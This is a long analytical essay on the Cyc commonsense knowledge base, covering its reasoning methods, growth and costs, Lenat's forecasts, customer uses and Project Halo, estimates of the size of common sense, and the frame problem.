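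A general theorem prover, a program that can combine any assertions in logical form, would search for this chain indirectly. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a parent who sees their daughter take her first step. To determine whether the parent is smiling, the prover assumes that the parent is not smiling and combines assertions two at a time (people love their children, a daughter is a child, and so on) until it reaches a contradiction, which takes about half a dozen steps. If the premises hold, the parent must be smiling. Since people usually, but not always, love their children, the result is a strong argument rather than a proof.

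McCarthy's note also considers whether Napoleon could have heard of Wellington's death. A person can hear of an event only after it happens, and can do things only while alive. If Napoleon had heard the news, Wellington would have died before him. But Wellington died in 1852, after Napoleon, so Napoleon never heard it.

Even this short argument needed repairs. McCarthy's first axioms treated every event the program could name as if it had happened, including Napoleon's hearing the news, so they contradicted history. He had to add the condition that the event occurred. He also noted that some events have no performer. Dying has to be one of them, because otherwise the rule about acting before death would put each death before itself. Guha had a more general worry, which McCarthy thought was justified, that if someone described an event with one wrong detail, the program might infer that the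 event had never happened and lose all its correct conclusions about it.

### The bronze statue

Some gaps become visible only when the program produces a strange conclusion. The journalist Clive Thompson reported in 2001 that Cyc had once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. Its builders had entered the first of these rules but not the second:

```
If X is bronze and X melts, X is still bronze.
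If X is a statue and X loses its shape, X is no longer a statue.
```

Cyc applied its assertions about bronze to the statue, and no other assertion blocked the conclusion. Aristotle used a bronze statue to distinguish a thing's matter from its form, but Cyc's staff had not thought they needed to write that distinction into Cyc.

As Matuszek and colleagues explain, CycL separates kinds of stuff from kinds of object, which handles cases like the halved peanut butter and the halved table. But this distinction does not cover melting. A general rule that melting an object changes its kind would be wrong, since a stolen statue is still stolen property after someone melts it. Somebody has to decide, for each kind of thing, whether being that kind of thing depends on shape. This is a small case of the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying what an event leaves unchanged.

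Around 1990, Cyc defined a substance as the set of all its instances, and Copeland found a related weakness in this definition. Under it, "Gold is valuable" means that every instance of gold is valuable. But anyone who knows that gold is valuable can infer that Copeland's belt buckle, which is not gold, would be valuable if it were gold. The definition does not support that inference, because the buckle is not in the set. Copeland thought such shortcuts would do little harm while the knowledge base was small, but would cause more trouble as it grew.

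### Expressive, fast or complete

Ideally, a reasoning system could express whatever people say, answer quickly, and find every conclusion that follows from its assertions (that is, be complete). No system can fully do all three.

CycL is very expressive. It is a higher-order language, which means it can make general statements about relations as well as about things. McCarthy's Advice Taker needed its own rule that "at" carries over from place to place. In CycL, one rule can cover all relations of this type:

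If P is a transitive relation, then P(x, y), P(y, z) → P(x, z)

Staff can then mark "located in" or "genls" as transitive with just one more assertion. CycL can also nest statements, for example to represent one country's hopes about another's beliefs about a third's plans.

First-order logic, which makes general statements only about things, has complete procedures. However, they may run forever when the answer does not follow, and a large knowledge base gives them an enormous number of combinations to try. Witbrock contrasted Cyc's four million assertions with the hundred or fewer that might be relevant to checking a proof. Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness implies that full higher-order logic has no complete procedure.

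Most builders of such systems get speed by using a weaker language. A knowledge graph, for instance, stores links between pairs of things. It cannot easily distinguish "every Swede has a king", where all Swedes share one king, from "every Swede has a mother", where they do not all share one. Lenat considered such languages baby talk. He kept a more expressive language and gave up completeness, the guarantee that a system can derive everything that follows from its statements. Copeland showed that this could make Cyc miss simple inferences. Around 1990, Cyc's general reasoning was guaranteed to work only for statements of a restricted form, roughly if-then rules with a single conclusion. Cyc might contain the statement that either a spark or a cigarette caused a fire, yet fail to infer that something caused it.

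To regain speed, Cyc's builders separated what the system stores from how it reasons. Each assertion is written in CycL and may also be stored in formats that suit particular methods. Specialised programs, called modules, work on those formats. One module handles transitive relations such as "located in". To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover might have to follow dozens of these links, but this module has worked out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. Other modules solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. They post results to a common workspace, where other modules can take up the simplified problem, and the system stops any module that exceeds its time limit.

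Cyc's staff wrote many modules after the system proved too slow for a new application. They showed its chain of reasoning to people who did the task quickly and asked them how they avoided so many steps. The answer often became a new module. The same slow interviewing had limited expert systems. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected knowledge to be the only thing missing, but in practice people also had to write many of the reasoning methods by hand.

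The general theorem prover remained as a last resort. Lenat eventually noticed that, over decades, more than a million queries in a row had called on it and timed out. His team switched it off in the early 2010s, and according to Lenat, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Since then, Cyc has been unable to reach any conclusion that its specialised modules cannot reach, even when people have entered every assertion the conclusion requires.

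## What did forty years of work on Cyc produce?

By 2022, Cyc held about 30 million assertions. Liu, who pieced its history together from public sources, estimated that it had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build. The assertions were meant to enable Cyc to learn by reading, but it never began to do so. It did become the basis of a small, profitable company that mostly helps other organisations search and combine their own data.

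### Size and cost

Lenat's papers support the early figures. In 1995, he reported about a million hand-written assertions, about 100,000 concepts and 100 person-years of work. He had also claimed a million assertions in 1989, but his team then moved to CycL and had to re-enter material. The total was about 1.5 million in 2001, four million by Witbrock's count in 2009, 15 million in 2015 and more than 25 million in 2021. The total doubled about every five and a half years between 1995 and 2022.

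These totals mix very different kinds of statement. In a 2022 history of the project, Lenat estimated that a single rule takes about 80 minutes, including discussion and testing. At that speed, someone working 2,000 hours a year could write 1,500 rules, so 2,000 person-years would produce three million. Even if everyone at Cycorp had done nothing else, only about a tenth of the 30 million assertions could be rules of that kind. The rest must be simpler statements that took much less time.

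Lenat thought the number of assertions was a "red herring". A single rule about occupations had saved his team from writing another million assertions such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". So a larger knowledge base does not necessarily contain more knowledge, and Cyc's growth from one million to 30 million assertions does not mean that it became thirty times more capable.

Cycorp had spent about $60 million by 2002, or roughly $40 for each assertion it then had. If the $200 million total is right, the later assertions cost about $5 each. The knowledge base may have begun to make its own growth easier, as Lenat had hoped. But the cost may also have fallen because Cycorp wrote more of the later assertions for customers, and formalising a bank's existing rules is easier than working out what everyone knows about statues.

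According to Stanford Magazine, the Austin consortium that funded Cyc for its first decade included Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard. The project became a separate company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994, and has relied on contracts ever since. The US military had provided about $25 million of the $60 million spent by 2002. Contracts kept the company out of debt but also diverted it from its goal. "Maybe 50 percent of the funding we get pushes us forward", Lenat said in 2005. If he was right, the 2,000 person-years considerably overstate the effort that went into common sense.

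### Lenat's forecasts

In 1985, Lenat and colleagues planned to build the knowledge base "over the coming decade", starting with encyclopedia articles. They thought there were about 400 kinds of article and aimed to encode one of each by 1988. Their staff would then copy and edit these to cover 30,000 articles by 1993. Most articles were a single paragraph, which took one person about a day, so they expected to need about 150 person-years. In 1990, Lenat and Guha still argued that the project might finish within five years.

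| Forecast made | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 | By 1990, staff were encoding what the articles left out instead |
| 1989 | By about 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | Cyc never became standard software |
| About 1991 | The crossover point in 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts | Cyc had about one million assertions in 1995 |
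| 1995 | Great progress in reading and machine learning within ten years | In 2006, a test of Cyc's reading gave correct sentences about half the time |
| 1997–98 | A generally intelligent machine by 2020 or 2025, according to press reports | Cyc did not become one |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | Cyc had about four million assertions in 2009 and 30 million in 2022 |
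| 2016 | Cyc was essentially "done" | It grew from about 15 million assertions to 30 million by 2022, but still did not learn by reading |

The 2001 forecast depended on volunteers adding to Cyc. Lenat was about to release part of it for free, and he expected the public to enter 10 million assertions in 2002 alone.

When Lenat said Cyc was done, he meant that its common sense was nearly complete, not that it had reached human level. He explained in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) that most of what remained to be added belonged to specialist fields such as finance or oncology. The year before, he had said the priming of the pump was 95% complete.

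Missed dates are weak evidence against a method, since a project can be late for lack of money or staff. The forecast of about 1991 is more damaging because it gave a quantity as well as a date. Cyc passed 10 million assertions some time between 2009 and 2015, yet people still had to check each new one by hand in 2023. If Lenat had replied that the count was never the right measure, his theory would have had no stated point at which Cyc should start learning on its own, and no amount of hand-written knowledge could have shown it to be wrong.

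### What customers used Cyc for

In 1995, Lenat expected Cyc to be useful long before it was intelligent. One prototype looked for mistakes in databases, such as records of employees who had joined a company before they were born or who were their own emergency contacts. He also wanted word processors to flag "sock" as a probable mistake for "dock" in a sentence about Huck resting his toes on a "warm rough wooden sock". He wrote that nobody knew whether something simpler, without any common sense, would do for such jobs, and that "the question will be settled empirically".

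Most of the customers' contracts are secret, so their experience with Cyc can't settle the question. Glaxo used Cyc to manage a thesaurus of drug and health-care terms, and the search engine Lycos used it until 2001 to work out which meaning of a search term a user wanted. The bank Goldman Sachs used it to monitor its own computer systems, according to the journalist Cade Metz in *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). Only two applications have detailed public descriptions.

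One application of Cyc was the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which Cycorp ran for the US government from 2004 to 2008. It covered more than 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks, in over 200,000 assertions. An analyst typed a question in fairly formal English, such as which terrorists could learn to make which biological agents. Cyc matched parts of the question to fragments of CycL and used its stored knowledge to discard readings that made no sense. The analyst picked the right fragments, and Cyc combined them into a query and returned the answers with its reasoning.

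Most of the contents were specialist facts, such as when a group was founded. An intelligence specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 of these an hour, so one person could have entered all 200,000 in about a year. At 80 minutes each, the same number of general rules would take more than 130 years. Common sense did help to interpret the questions and to infer things such as who could learn to make what. It is unclear how much it improved the answers, because nobody published a comparison with an ordinary database.

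Cyc could still give silly answers. In 2003, *U.S. News & World Report* described how Cyc, when developing a scenario for an attack on the Hoover Dam, proposed using 1,000 dolphins trained by al-Qaeda and carrying explosives. Most people would immediately object that the dam is in a desert. However, this is only one anecdote, and a program that invents scenarios should be imaginative.

The other well-documented customer is the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, where researchers used Cyc to find patients for studies of heart surgery. They typed a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation that drains fluid from around the heart). As with the terrorism system, they then chose among Cyc's suggested interpretations. By 2012, Cyc was one part of a larger system there. It turned each request into a formal query, ran the query on a database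 of 120 million simple facts and drew further inferences from the results.

The best evidence that Cyc's breadth was useful comes from figures Lenat gave for this project in 2019. His team had added 120,000 assertions for the clinic, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, but 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions predated the project. Evidently a new application could draw on a lot of old work, as Lenat had predicted in the 1980s. We can't tell from this figure whether the old assertions were necessary, since a system written only for heart surgery might have answered the same questions with far fewer assertions.

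Some former employees have described Cyc's customer projects in anonymous comments online, which nobody has verified. One wrote that some customers would have done better with software made for their own problem. According to this commenter, much of Cyc's apparent intelligence on such projects came from hand-written algorithms, and programmers sometimes stayed up late coding an answer for the next day's demonstration, which Lenat would then believe Cyc had derived from general principles. The same commenters also praised the company's intellectual culture and its work on reasoning with very large knowledge bases. A former summer employee, who had entered facts such as "A cat has four legs", came away convinced that formal logic was a poor model of human thought.

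Cycorp described its business in similar terms. At a 2018 meeting of expert-systems pioneers, a speaker from the company said, "We are the last surviving large expert system company."

### Project Halo

Cyc took one demanding exam that outsiders set and marked. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences. To find out what existing methods could do, it paid three teams to encode 70 pages of an introductory college chemistry textbook. Their systems then took an exam modelled on the Advanced Placement test, which American school students take to earn university credit. Cycorp and the German company Ontoprise each supplied a team, and the research institute SRI International led the third, with help from Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin.

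The teams had four months and 50 sample questions. Vulcan then locked their systems away and released 100 new questions, half multiple choice and half requiring written answers. None of the systems had to read English, because the teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their own formal languages. A committee checked that the translations added no information. Three chemistry professors marked the answers, scoring correctness and quality of explanation separately.

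All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most of their correctness marks were above 40%, which corresponds to about 3 on the test's five-point scale. Human candidates averaged 2.82. The SRI team came first, Ontoprise second and Cycorp third. UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, an account by members of the winning team, notes that a 3 was enough for credit at some leading universities.

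Cycorp lost many of its marks on multiple choice, where it scored just over 50% and the other two about 70%. When its system could not prove any answer, it tried to rule out the wrong ones, but it sometimes returned several letters and got no credit. It did slightly better than the others on the detailed written questions, most of which were calculations. Its explanations were usually correct but far too long. Some ran to more than 16 pages, with so much arithmetic that the chemistry was hard to find.

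The important comparison for Cyc is with Ontoprise, which started from nothing and wrote 41 concepts, 47 relations and 345 rules and facts for answering the questions. Cycorp started with thousands of Cyc's existing concepts, and its knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the other teams'. Vulcan and the teams found no measurable advantage from the extra knowledge, and it probably made Cycorp's system slower. When the teams later reran the exam on improved versions of their systems, Ontoprise's took 9 minutes, SRI's half an hour and Cycorp's about 27 hours.

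This was not mainly a test of common sense, and Cycorp had only four months to connect new chemistry to Cyc's existing knowledge. But the exam included a group of freer questions that went somewhat beyond the textbook, and a few called for everyday knowledge, such as why tap water conducts electricity when pure water hardly does. Cyc should have had its best chance on these questions, yet SRI's system clearly beat it. SRI also had four chemists helping to write its knowledge, while Cycorp relied on its own staff, so the quality of the chemistry may explain part of the gap.

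All three systems failed to answer a question about the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of HNO₃. The first is the number of oxygen atoms in a molecule, and the second is the number of molecules. The systems held the relevant facts but had no method for comparing two things and stating how they differ. This is a problem for Lenat's hypothesis that machines lack only knowledge, unless a method of comparison also counts as knowledge.

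The encoding cost each team about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that price, a thousand-page textbook would cost $10 million. *Project Halo Update* describes Vulcan's next step, a system called AURA that let experts in physics, chemistry and biology write the knowledge themselves.

### Why Cyc did not learn to read

Translating CycL into English is fairly easy. Cyc stores the words that name each concept, so it can turn "(genls Dog Mammal)" into "Dogs are mammals", and by about 2000 it did this well enough to be useful. Translating English into CycL is much harder, and it is the direction that matters for learning. In one of Lenat's example sentences, Mary puts water in a kettle and, after the whistle, pours the water into her cup. The sentence doesn't say that the water is cold at its first mention and hot at its second, but a translator into Japanese has to know this because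 Japanese uses different words for cold and hot water.

Cyc used several methods to interpret sentences. The quickest and crudest looked for keywords. If "embassy", "grenade" and "suicide attack" appeared together, Cyc could guess what kind of event the sentence described. Other methods used hand-written templates. In "X was involved in kidnapping Y", X is the culprit and Y the victim. "The heart of Baghdad" fits a template in which the heart of any city means its centre. The slowest and most careful method worked out the grammar of the whole sentence and built a meaning from it. Cycorp also lists a 2006 paper on using Cyc's knowledge to choose between the senses of a word, which is the kind of help common sense was supposed to provide.

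Early reports were encouraging. In 1994, Guha and Lenat wrote that Cyc could work out the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. When it knew all the names in a sentence, it could usually get the meaning too. In 2006, Panton and colleagues described a system that combined grammatical and statistical methods and used Cyc to check the results. Human reviewers found that its sentences were correct about 50% of the time. The two figures come from different tasks, so they do not show that Cyc got worse.

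An accuracy of 50% is too low for a program that is supposed to teach itself. If the errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on two sentences the program added without supervision has only a 25% chance of resting on correct premises. A person therefore has to check every sentence, so the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck remains.

Cyc's known applications mostly avoided the problem of understanding unrestricted language. Users at the Cleveland Clinic typed short, predictable phrases and confirmed what they meant. In MathCraft, a game in which children learn arithmetic by correcting a simulated pupil, players could only choose from sentences that Cyc had written.

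Lenat and Marcus acknowledged in 2023 that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding English. This is hard to reconcile with Lenat's argument that a program needs hand-written common sense before it can learn by reading. Cyc had by far the largest store of hand-written common sense, yet it often understood English less well than systems that had none. Cyc may have needed several times as many assertions, but Lenat had already declared its common sense almost complete.

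### What critics and defenders said

In 2015, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". His criticism was predictable, since he works on machine learning and sees little value in hand-written knowledge. But Ernest Davis, a specialist in commonsense reasoning, wrote in *Evaluating CYC* (2016) that even researchers who build knowledge bases more or less shared this opinion. He thought Cycorp could improve its reputation by showing that Cyc did any one task of the company's choice outstandingly well, as IBM had done when its Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

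Davis and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols and rules, had been more cautious the year before. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they found it very hard for an outsider to judge what Cyc had accomplished, because its builders had published little and no one had evaluated it systematically. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of Cyc was common sense and how much was specialist material on subjects such as medical records and terrorism.

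Liu, who had another decade of evidence, was blunter about Cyc and found "no evidence of its general intelligence". That accurately describes the public record, but it would go too far as a judgment on hand-written knowledge in general, because Cyc was one project, run by one leader for almost four decades, on a budget that some AI companies now spend on training a single model.

Lenat defended Cyc by arguing that it could reason, while its rivals only matched patterns. In the 2000s he liked to ask whether the Space Needle is taller than the Eiffel Tower. Google would find pages with both heights, but the user had to compare them, whereas Cyc could answer the question. This was a fair criticism of search engines at the time, but better inference than a search engine's still falls far short of human-level intelligence. Lenat also noted that Cycorp had stayed profitable without borrowing. That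 shows customers found Cyc worth paying for, although other companies made money from similar work without any theory of common sense.

Marcus defended Cyc's abilities rather than its progress toward its goal. In their 2023 paper, he and Lenat valued its ability to justify a conclusion step by step from assertions that people have checked, and they thought language models needed something similar. Wolfram agreed "wholeheartedly" with Lenat that a useful AI must have a great deal of knowledge of the world built in, but that principle doesn't settle whether people have to write that knowledge.

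Outsiders can check even less now than Davis and Marcus could. Cycorp removed most of its technical documentation from the web between 2014 and 2016, stopped distributing the free version in 2017 and withdrew the researchers' version around 2019. Cyc's method for choosing which reasoning modules to run is a trade secret. Cyc has no published score on the Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Lenat had cited since the 1990s as proof that machines need common sense. Liu wrote to the company to ask about benchmark results, its current leadership and whether the Cleveland Clinic still used Cyc, and got no reply. Lenat had died in 2023, but Cycorp was still advertising Cyc to businesses in 2025.

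## How many facts would have to be written, and could that be finished by 2100?

Lenat began Cyc expecting to need about a million rules. In 2018, with about 25 million entered, he said his estimate had been off by an order of magnitude and that he might not have started if he had known how big the job was. By then his target was 100 million assertions. A staff the size of Cycorp's could reach that number before 2100 at Cyc's average pace, but it is much harder to say whether those assertions would include the ones the program needed.

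### Estimates of the size of common sense

The first estimates came from a meeting at Stanford in 1983. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript from a later meeting of expert-systems pioneers, Lenat recalled that three colleagues had each estimated the number of facts in a different way and had all arrived at about a million. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, started from how long people take to fix a concept in long-term memory. Marvin Minsky used the number of words in a dictionary, and the computer scientist Alan Kay used encyclopedia articles.

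Lenat and Feigenbaum published similar calculations in 1987, though they credited the memory estimate to Minsky. They added the estimate based on brain cells in the 1991 version of their paper.

| Starting point | Calculation | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 30,000 articles × 30 concepts each | 900,000 |
| Dictionary | 200,000 words × a few languages | 600,000 to 1 million, for three to five languages |
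| Long-term memory | 200,000 hours from birth to age 21 × 4 new concepts an hour | 800,000 |
| Brain cells | 1 trillion cells, one for each pair of concepts | 1 million, because a million concepts form a trillion pairs |

These results agree, but each calculation contains a guess. Nobody had measured the rate of four concepts an hour, and 200,000 hours is slightly more than all the hours in those 21 years, including sleep. Counting only 16 waking hours a day gives about 490,000 concepts. The dictionary calculation gives only 200,000 for someone who speaks one language, though such people also have common sense. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum had themselves set aside estimates based on brain cells, which they said gave much larger numbers of uncertain meaning.

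The table also includes counts of concepts. Cyc had about 10 assertions per concept in 1995 and about 17 in 2018, so a million concepts would mean 10 to 17 million assertions. Cyc has already passed both the million concepts and that range of assertions. It had 1.5 million concepts in 2018, although Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected 20–50% of the original million to be enough.

Lenat's later estimates varied much more. His team's 1989 book estimated that the first million assertions would cover about 0.1% of common sense, which implies a billion in all. In 1991, he expected Cyc to start learning on its own at 10 million. The figure of 100 million dates from about 2001. Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* quotes an article in which the journalist David Auerbach reported it as the number Cyc would need to reason like a human, but gave no calculation to support it.

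The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the size of human memory from experiments on how much people retained of what they read, saw or heard. They retained roughly two bits a second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In 1986 he concluded that an adult remembers about a billion bits. Someone awake for 16 hours a day would reach that total in about 24 years if they forgot nothing. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* contrasts his approach with counting synapses, the connections between brain cells. Estimates of their number range from 10^13 to 10^15, but nobody knows how many store memories.

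A billion bits would hold, very roughly, 16 million assertions. Choosing one of Cyc's 1.5 million concepts takes about 20.5 bits, because 2^20.5 is about 1.5 million, so an assertion that joins three concepts takes about 62 bits. Many memories are personal, such as the faces of friends, and Cyc would not need those. But Landauer's billion-bit figure leaves out the abilities people use to perceive and reason, as the title of his *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988) makes clear, and a machine would need those too.

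### Why counts mislead

The estimates run from about 10 million assertions to a billion, partly because assertions vary in how much knowledge they contain. With Cyc's rule about occupations, about a thousand assertions express the same knowledge as the million needed to write out every pair of occupations. Concept counts have the same problem. Lenat and colleagues give the example of LiquidForm(nitrogen), a term that Cyc can build from two existing ones, so it doesn't need a separate concept for liquid nitrogen.

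Exceptions increase the count further. Auerbach's example is "Cats have four legs". Some cats have lost a leg, and a mutant cat might have five, so Cyc's staff had to write a more complicated rule. He called adding such exceptions a "snowballing programming burden".

People don't agree on what to call the things they are counting. Guinness World Records' *Largest expert system* credits Cyc with more than 30 million rules in January 2022, but at most about a tenth of Cyc's assertions can be general rules of the kind that take 80 minutes to write. How long the remaining work would take depends heavily on whether the missing items are rules of that kind or simpler statements.

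### Labour and cost

Cyc has averaged 15,000 assertions per person-year (30 million in 2,000 person-years), but only 1,500 general rules per person-year. Labour has cost about $100,000 per person-year. Stanford Magazine reported that Cyc had used $60 million and 600 person-years by 2002, and the later totals of $200 million and 2,000 person-years give the same average. The table spreads the work over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100.

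| Work | Pace per person-year | Person-years | People needed until 2100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing 70 million assertions | 15,000 | 4,700 | 63 | $470 million |
| 100 million rules, starting again | 1,500 | 67,000 | 900 | $6.7 billion |
| 1 billion rules | 1,500 | 670,000 | 9,000 | $67 billion |

Cycorp had 65 employees in 2018, which is enough for the first row. Most had doctorates in philosophy, because Lenat found philosophers cheaper to employ than computer scientists and easier to train in CycL. The second row would take 900 people, and plenty of companies employ that many for decades. Salaries will rise, and the $100,000 is not adjusted for inflation, but even at twice that figure, 100 million rules would cost about $13 billion.

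Members of a large staff would contradict one another, but Cyc can tolerate some contradictions. Lenat gave up on making the whole knowledge base consistent and required only that each microtheory be more or less consistent. He compared this to knowing that the Earth is round while living as though it were flat, which works because the ground nearby is flat.

The average pace is less reliable than it looks in the table. Cyc gained its first million assertions at about 10,000 per person-year. Between 1995 and 2002 it gained roughly half a million more in about 500 person-years, or only 1,000 per person-year. From 2002 to 2022 the pace was about 20,000. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected copying to speed up the work as the knowledge base grew, but they also thought staff might take longer to find related concepts. The faster pace after 2002 does not show which effect was larger, because the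 later assertions may have been easier to write.

The planners of 1983 expected the job to take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. Cyc used 2,000, so their estimate of the labour was about right, but they were wrong about what it would achieve.

### Extrapolating Cyc's growth

Cyc's total has doubled roughly every six years. If that continues, it will grow from 30 million to 100 million in a little over ten years (log₂(100/30) ≈ 1.7 doublings), by about 2032. It would reach a billion after about 5.1 doublings, in about 2052, decades before 2100.

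The trend is weak evidence, however, because it is fitted to a handful of totals from one company, which changed its language, its customers and the kinds of statement it counted. It also does not account for the labour required. To add 70 million assertions by 2032 at 15,000 per person-year, Cycorp would have needed about 450 people from 2022 onwards, seven times its 2018 staff. If the doubling continued until 2100, Cyc would have about 250 billion assertions, and Cycorp would need well over a million people during the last six years to keep up. Growth would have to slow long before then unless assertions could be written enormously faster, for example by machines.

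### Coverage

Even a correct total would not guarantee that a program had everything it needed in a particular situation. Suppose a situation requires 20 pieces of knowledge, and the program has each one with probability p. If the pieces are independent, so that having one says nothing about having another, the probability that the program has all 20 is p^20:

- p = 0.95 gives 0.95^20 ≈ 36%
- p = 0.99 gives 0.99^20 ≈ 82%
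- p = 0.999 gives 0.999^20 ≈ 98%

A task could plausibly need twenty pieces of knowledge, since McCarthy's trip to the airport took sixteen premises. A program with 95% of the relevant knowledge would have all sixteen only 44% of the time. By this standard, Lenat and Feigenbaum's threshold of half of common sense looks very low, because the chance of having all 20 pieces would be about one in a million. But they were asking how often a listener must recognise a concept before conversation becomes practical, which is an easier requirement because a listener can ask about a concept it lacks.

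The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic, because staff who write about kitchens tend to cover kettles, taps and cups together. In the most favourable case, each piece is still present 95% of the time, but the gaps all occur in the same situations, so the program has all 20 pieces in 95% of situations and none in the other 5%. Real knowledge bases should have all 20 in between 36% and 95% of situations. A missing piece also doesn't always make the program fail, because it may be able to use a more general rule instead.

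### The long tail of rare situations

Most of the facts a person knows are rarely needed, but the person often needs one of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual event, and each happens to a given person once in ten years. That person will meet nearly three of them a day on average. This pattern, in which many rare cases together make up a large share of all cases, is called a long tail.

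Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of someone accidentally drilling a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine still works for large parts but that a small one might fall through the hole, even if they had never imagined such an accident. A typical expert system could not adapt. A program with general rules about holes, sizes and falling might, which is the best argument for writing down general knowledge. But it would need all of those rules and a way to determine that they applied to a damaged machine.

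A long tail makes the last few per cent of coverage very expensive. Nobody has measured how often people use each piece of common sense, but word frequencies offer a rough model. In ordinary text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. If a billion pieces of knowledge followed the same pattern, and staff wrote the most useful ones first, the results would be:

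| Pieces written | Share of needs covered | Chance of having all 20 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 84% | 3% |
| 100 million | 89% | 10% |
| 345 million | 95% | 36% |
| 808 million | 99% | 82% |

These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Cyc. If the total were smaller or the pattern fell off more steeply, 100 million pieces would cover much more. General rules could also cover many rare cases at once. But under this model, expanding the knowledge base from 30 million to 100 million pieces raises coverage by only about six percentage points.

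The model also assumes that staff know which missing piece would be most useful to write next. In practice they find gaps by reading texts closely or by noticing a strange conclusion, as with the melted statue. With 345 million pieces written, the program would lack a piece it needed in 64% of situations, so failures would be easy to find. But even the most useful missing piece would be needed only about once in 370 million situations, so fixing one failure would prevent almost no others unless staff found a general rule behind it.

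Nine hundred people could write 100 million rules by 2100 for less than $10 billion, and governments and companies have paid for larger projects, so money and headcount are not the binding limit. But nobody can predict how long it would take to find out what is missing. In another session of the 2018 meeting that the Computer History Museum transcribed, Lenat said that his team had solved the three or four big problems he had seen in expert systems, and had then uncovered "approximately 136 other big problems" that he hadn't thought of.

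## What would a finished knowledge base have to be able to do?

To support human-level intelligence, a finished knowledge base would have to meet at least six requirements. A program using it must be able to predict what an event changes and what stays the same. Its builders must be able to describe ordinary events without spending months on each. The program must find the few relevant assertions among millions, weigh conflicting evidence, and learn from text while correcting its own mistakes. It also needs the skills that people have but cannot put into words.

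### Predicting what changes

If a knowledge base records that John woke up and then ate breakfast, ordinary logic cannot prove that he is still awake unless someone has also stated that eating breakfast leaves people awake. Researchers call such a statement a frame axiom, and almost every pairing of an event with a fact needs one. With Cyc's 11,000 types of event and only 1,000 kinds of fact, there could be up to 11 million frame axioms. McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes identified this as the frame problem in 1969.

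The obvious remedy is a single default, that facts stay true unless something ends them. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested it on an example now called the Yale shooting problem, after their university. It has four axioms:

1. At the start, the victim is alive.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, the victim is dead afterwards, and the shot is "abnormal" with respect to his being alive.
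4. A fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

Someone loads the gun, waits and then shoots. The program considers every course of events that fits the axioms, discards those with an unnecessary abnormality, and concludes only what is true in all the rest. At least one abnormality is unavoidable. If waiting is normal, the gun stays loaded, and axiom 3 then makes the shot abnormal. But two courses of events have exactly one:

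| After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive, loaded | Alive, loaded | Dead | The shot ends his life |
| Alive, loaded | Alive, unloaded | Alive | Waiting unloads the gun |

The second course of events is absurd, since nothing happened to the gun. A program could arrive at it by working backwards from the assumption that the shot is normal. The victim then survives, so the gun cannot have been loaded and must have become unloaded during the wait. Neither course includes an abnormality that could be removed, so the program can conclude only that the victim is either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in three different logics. Cyc's preference for the more specific rule does not help, because the conflict is between two uses of the same default.

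One proposed fix was to prefer the course of events whose abnormalities come latest. This gives the right answer here, since the shot comes after the wait. It works badly when an owner parks a car in the morning and finds it missing in the evening, because the program would put the theft at the last possible moment. Hanks and McDermott also objected that the answer now depended mainly on the preference for late abnormalities, which people had to justify separately for each kind of problem. They concluded that the existing logics were "inherently incapable" of this kind of reasoning. A review of *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, their 1987 paper on the problem, called that claim unproved.

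Another fix, which Schubert developed, is to write down everything that can change a given fact, so that no defaults are needed. If a wall changes colour only when somebody paints or papers it, and nobody has, then its colour is the same as before. A loaded gun becomes unloaded only if someone fires it or takes out the ammunition, so waiting leaves it loaded. This solves the shooting problem as long as the list is complete, but the list for walls is not, because sunlight, smoke and floods can also change a wall's colour.

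Listing the conditions for an action to succeed is similarly difficult. To start a car, you need the key, fuel and a charged battery. You also need to be able to reach the pedals, and there must be no chewing gum in the ignition or potato in the tailpipe. Nobody can finish this list, a difficulty McCarthy called the qualification problem. Even with a finished list, a program could not check every item before each trip. It has to assume that the tailpipe is clear, but consider that it might be blocked if a child with a sack of potatoes has been playing behind the car.

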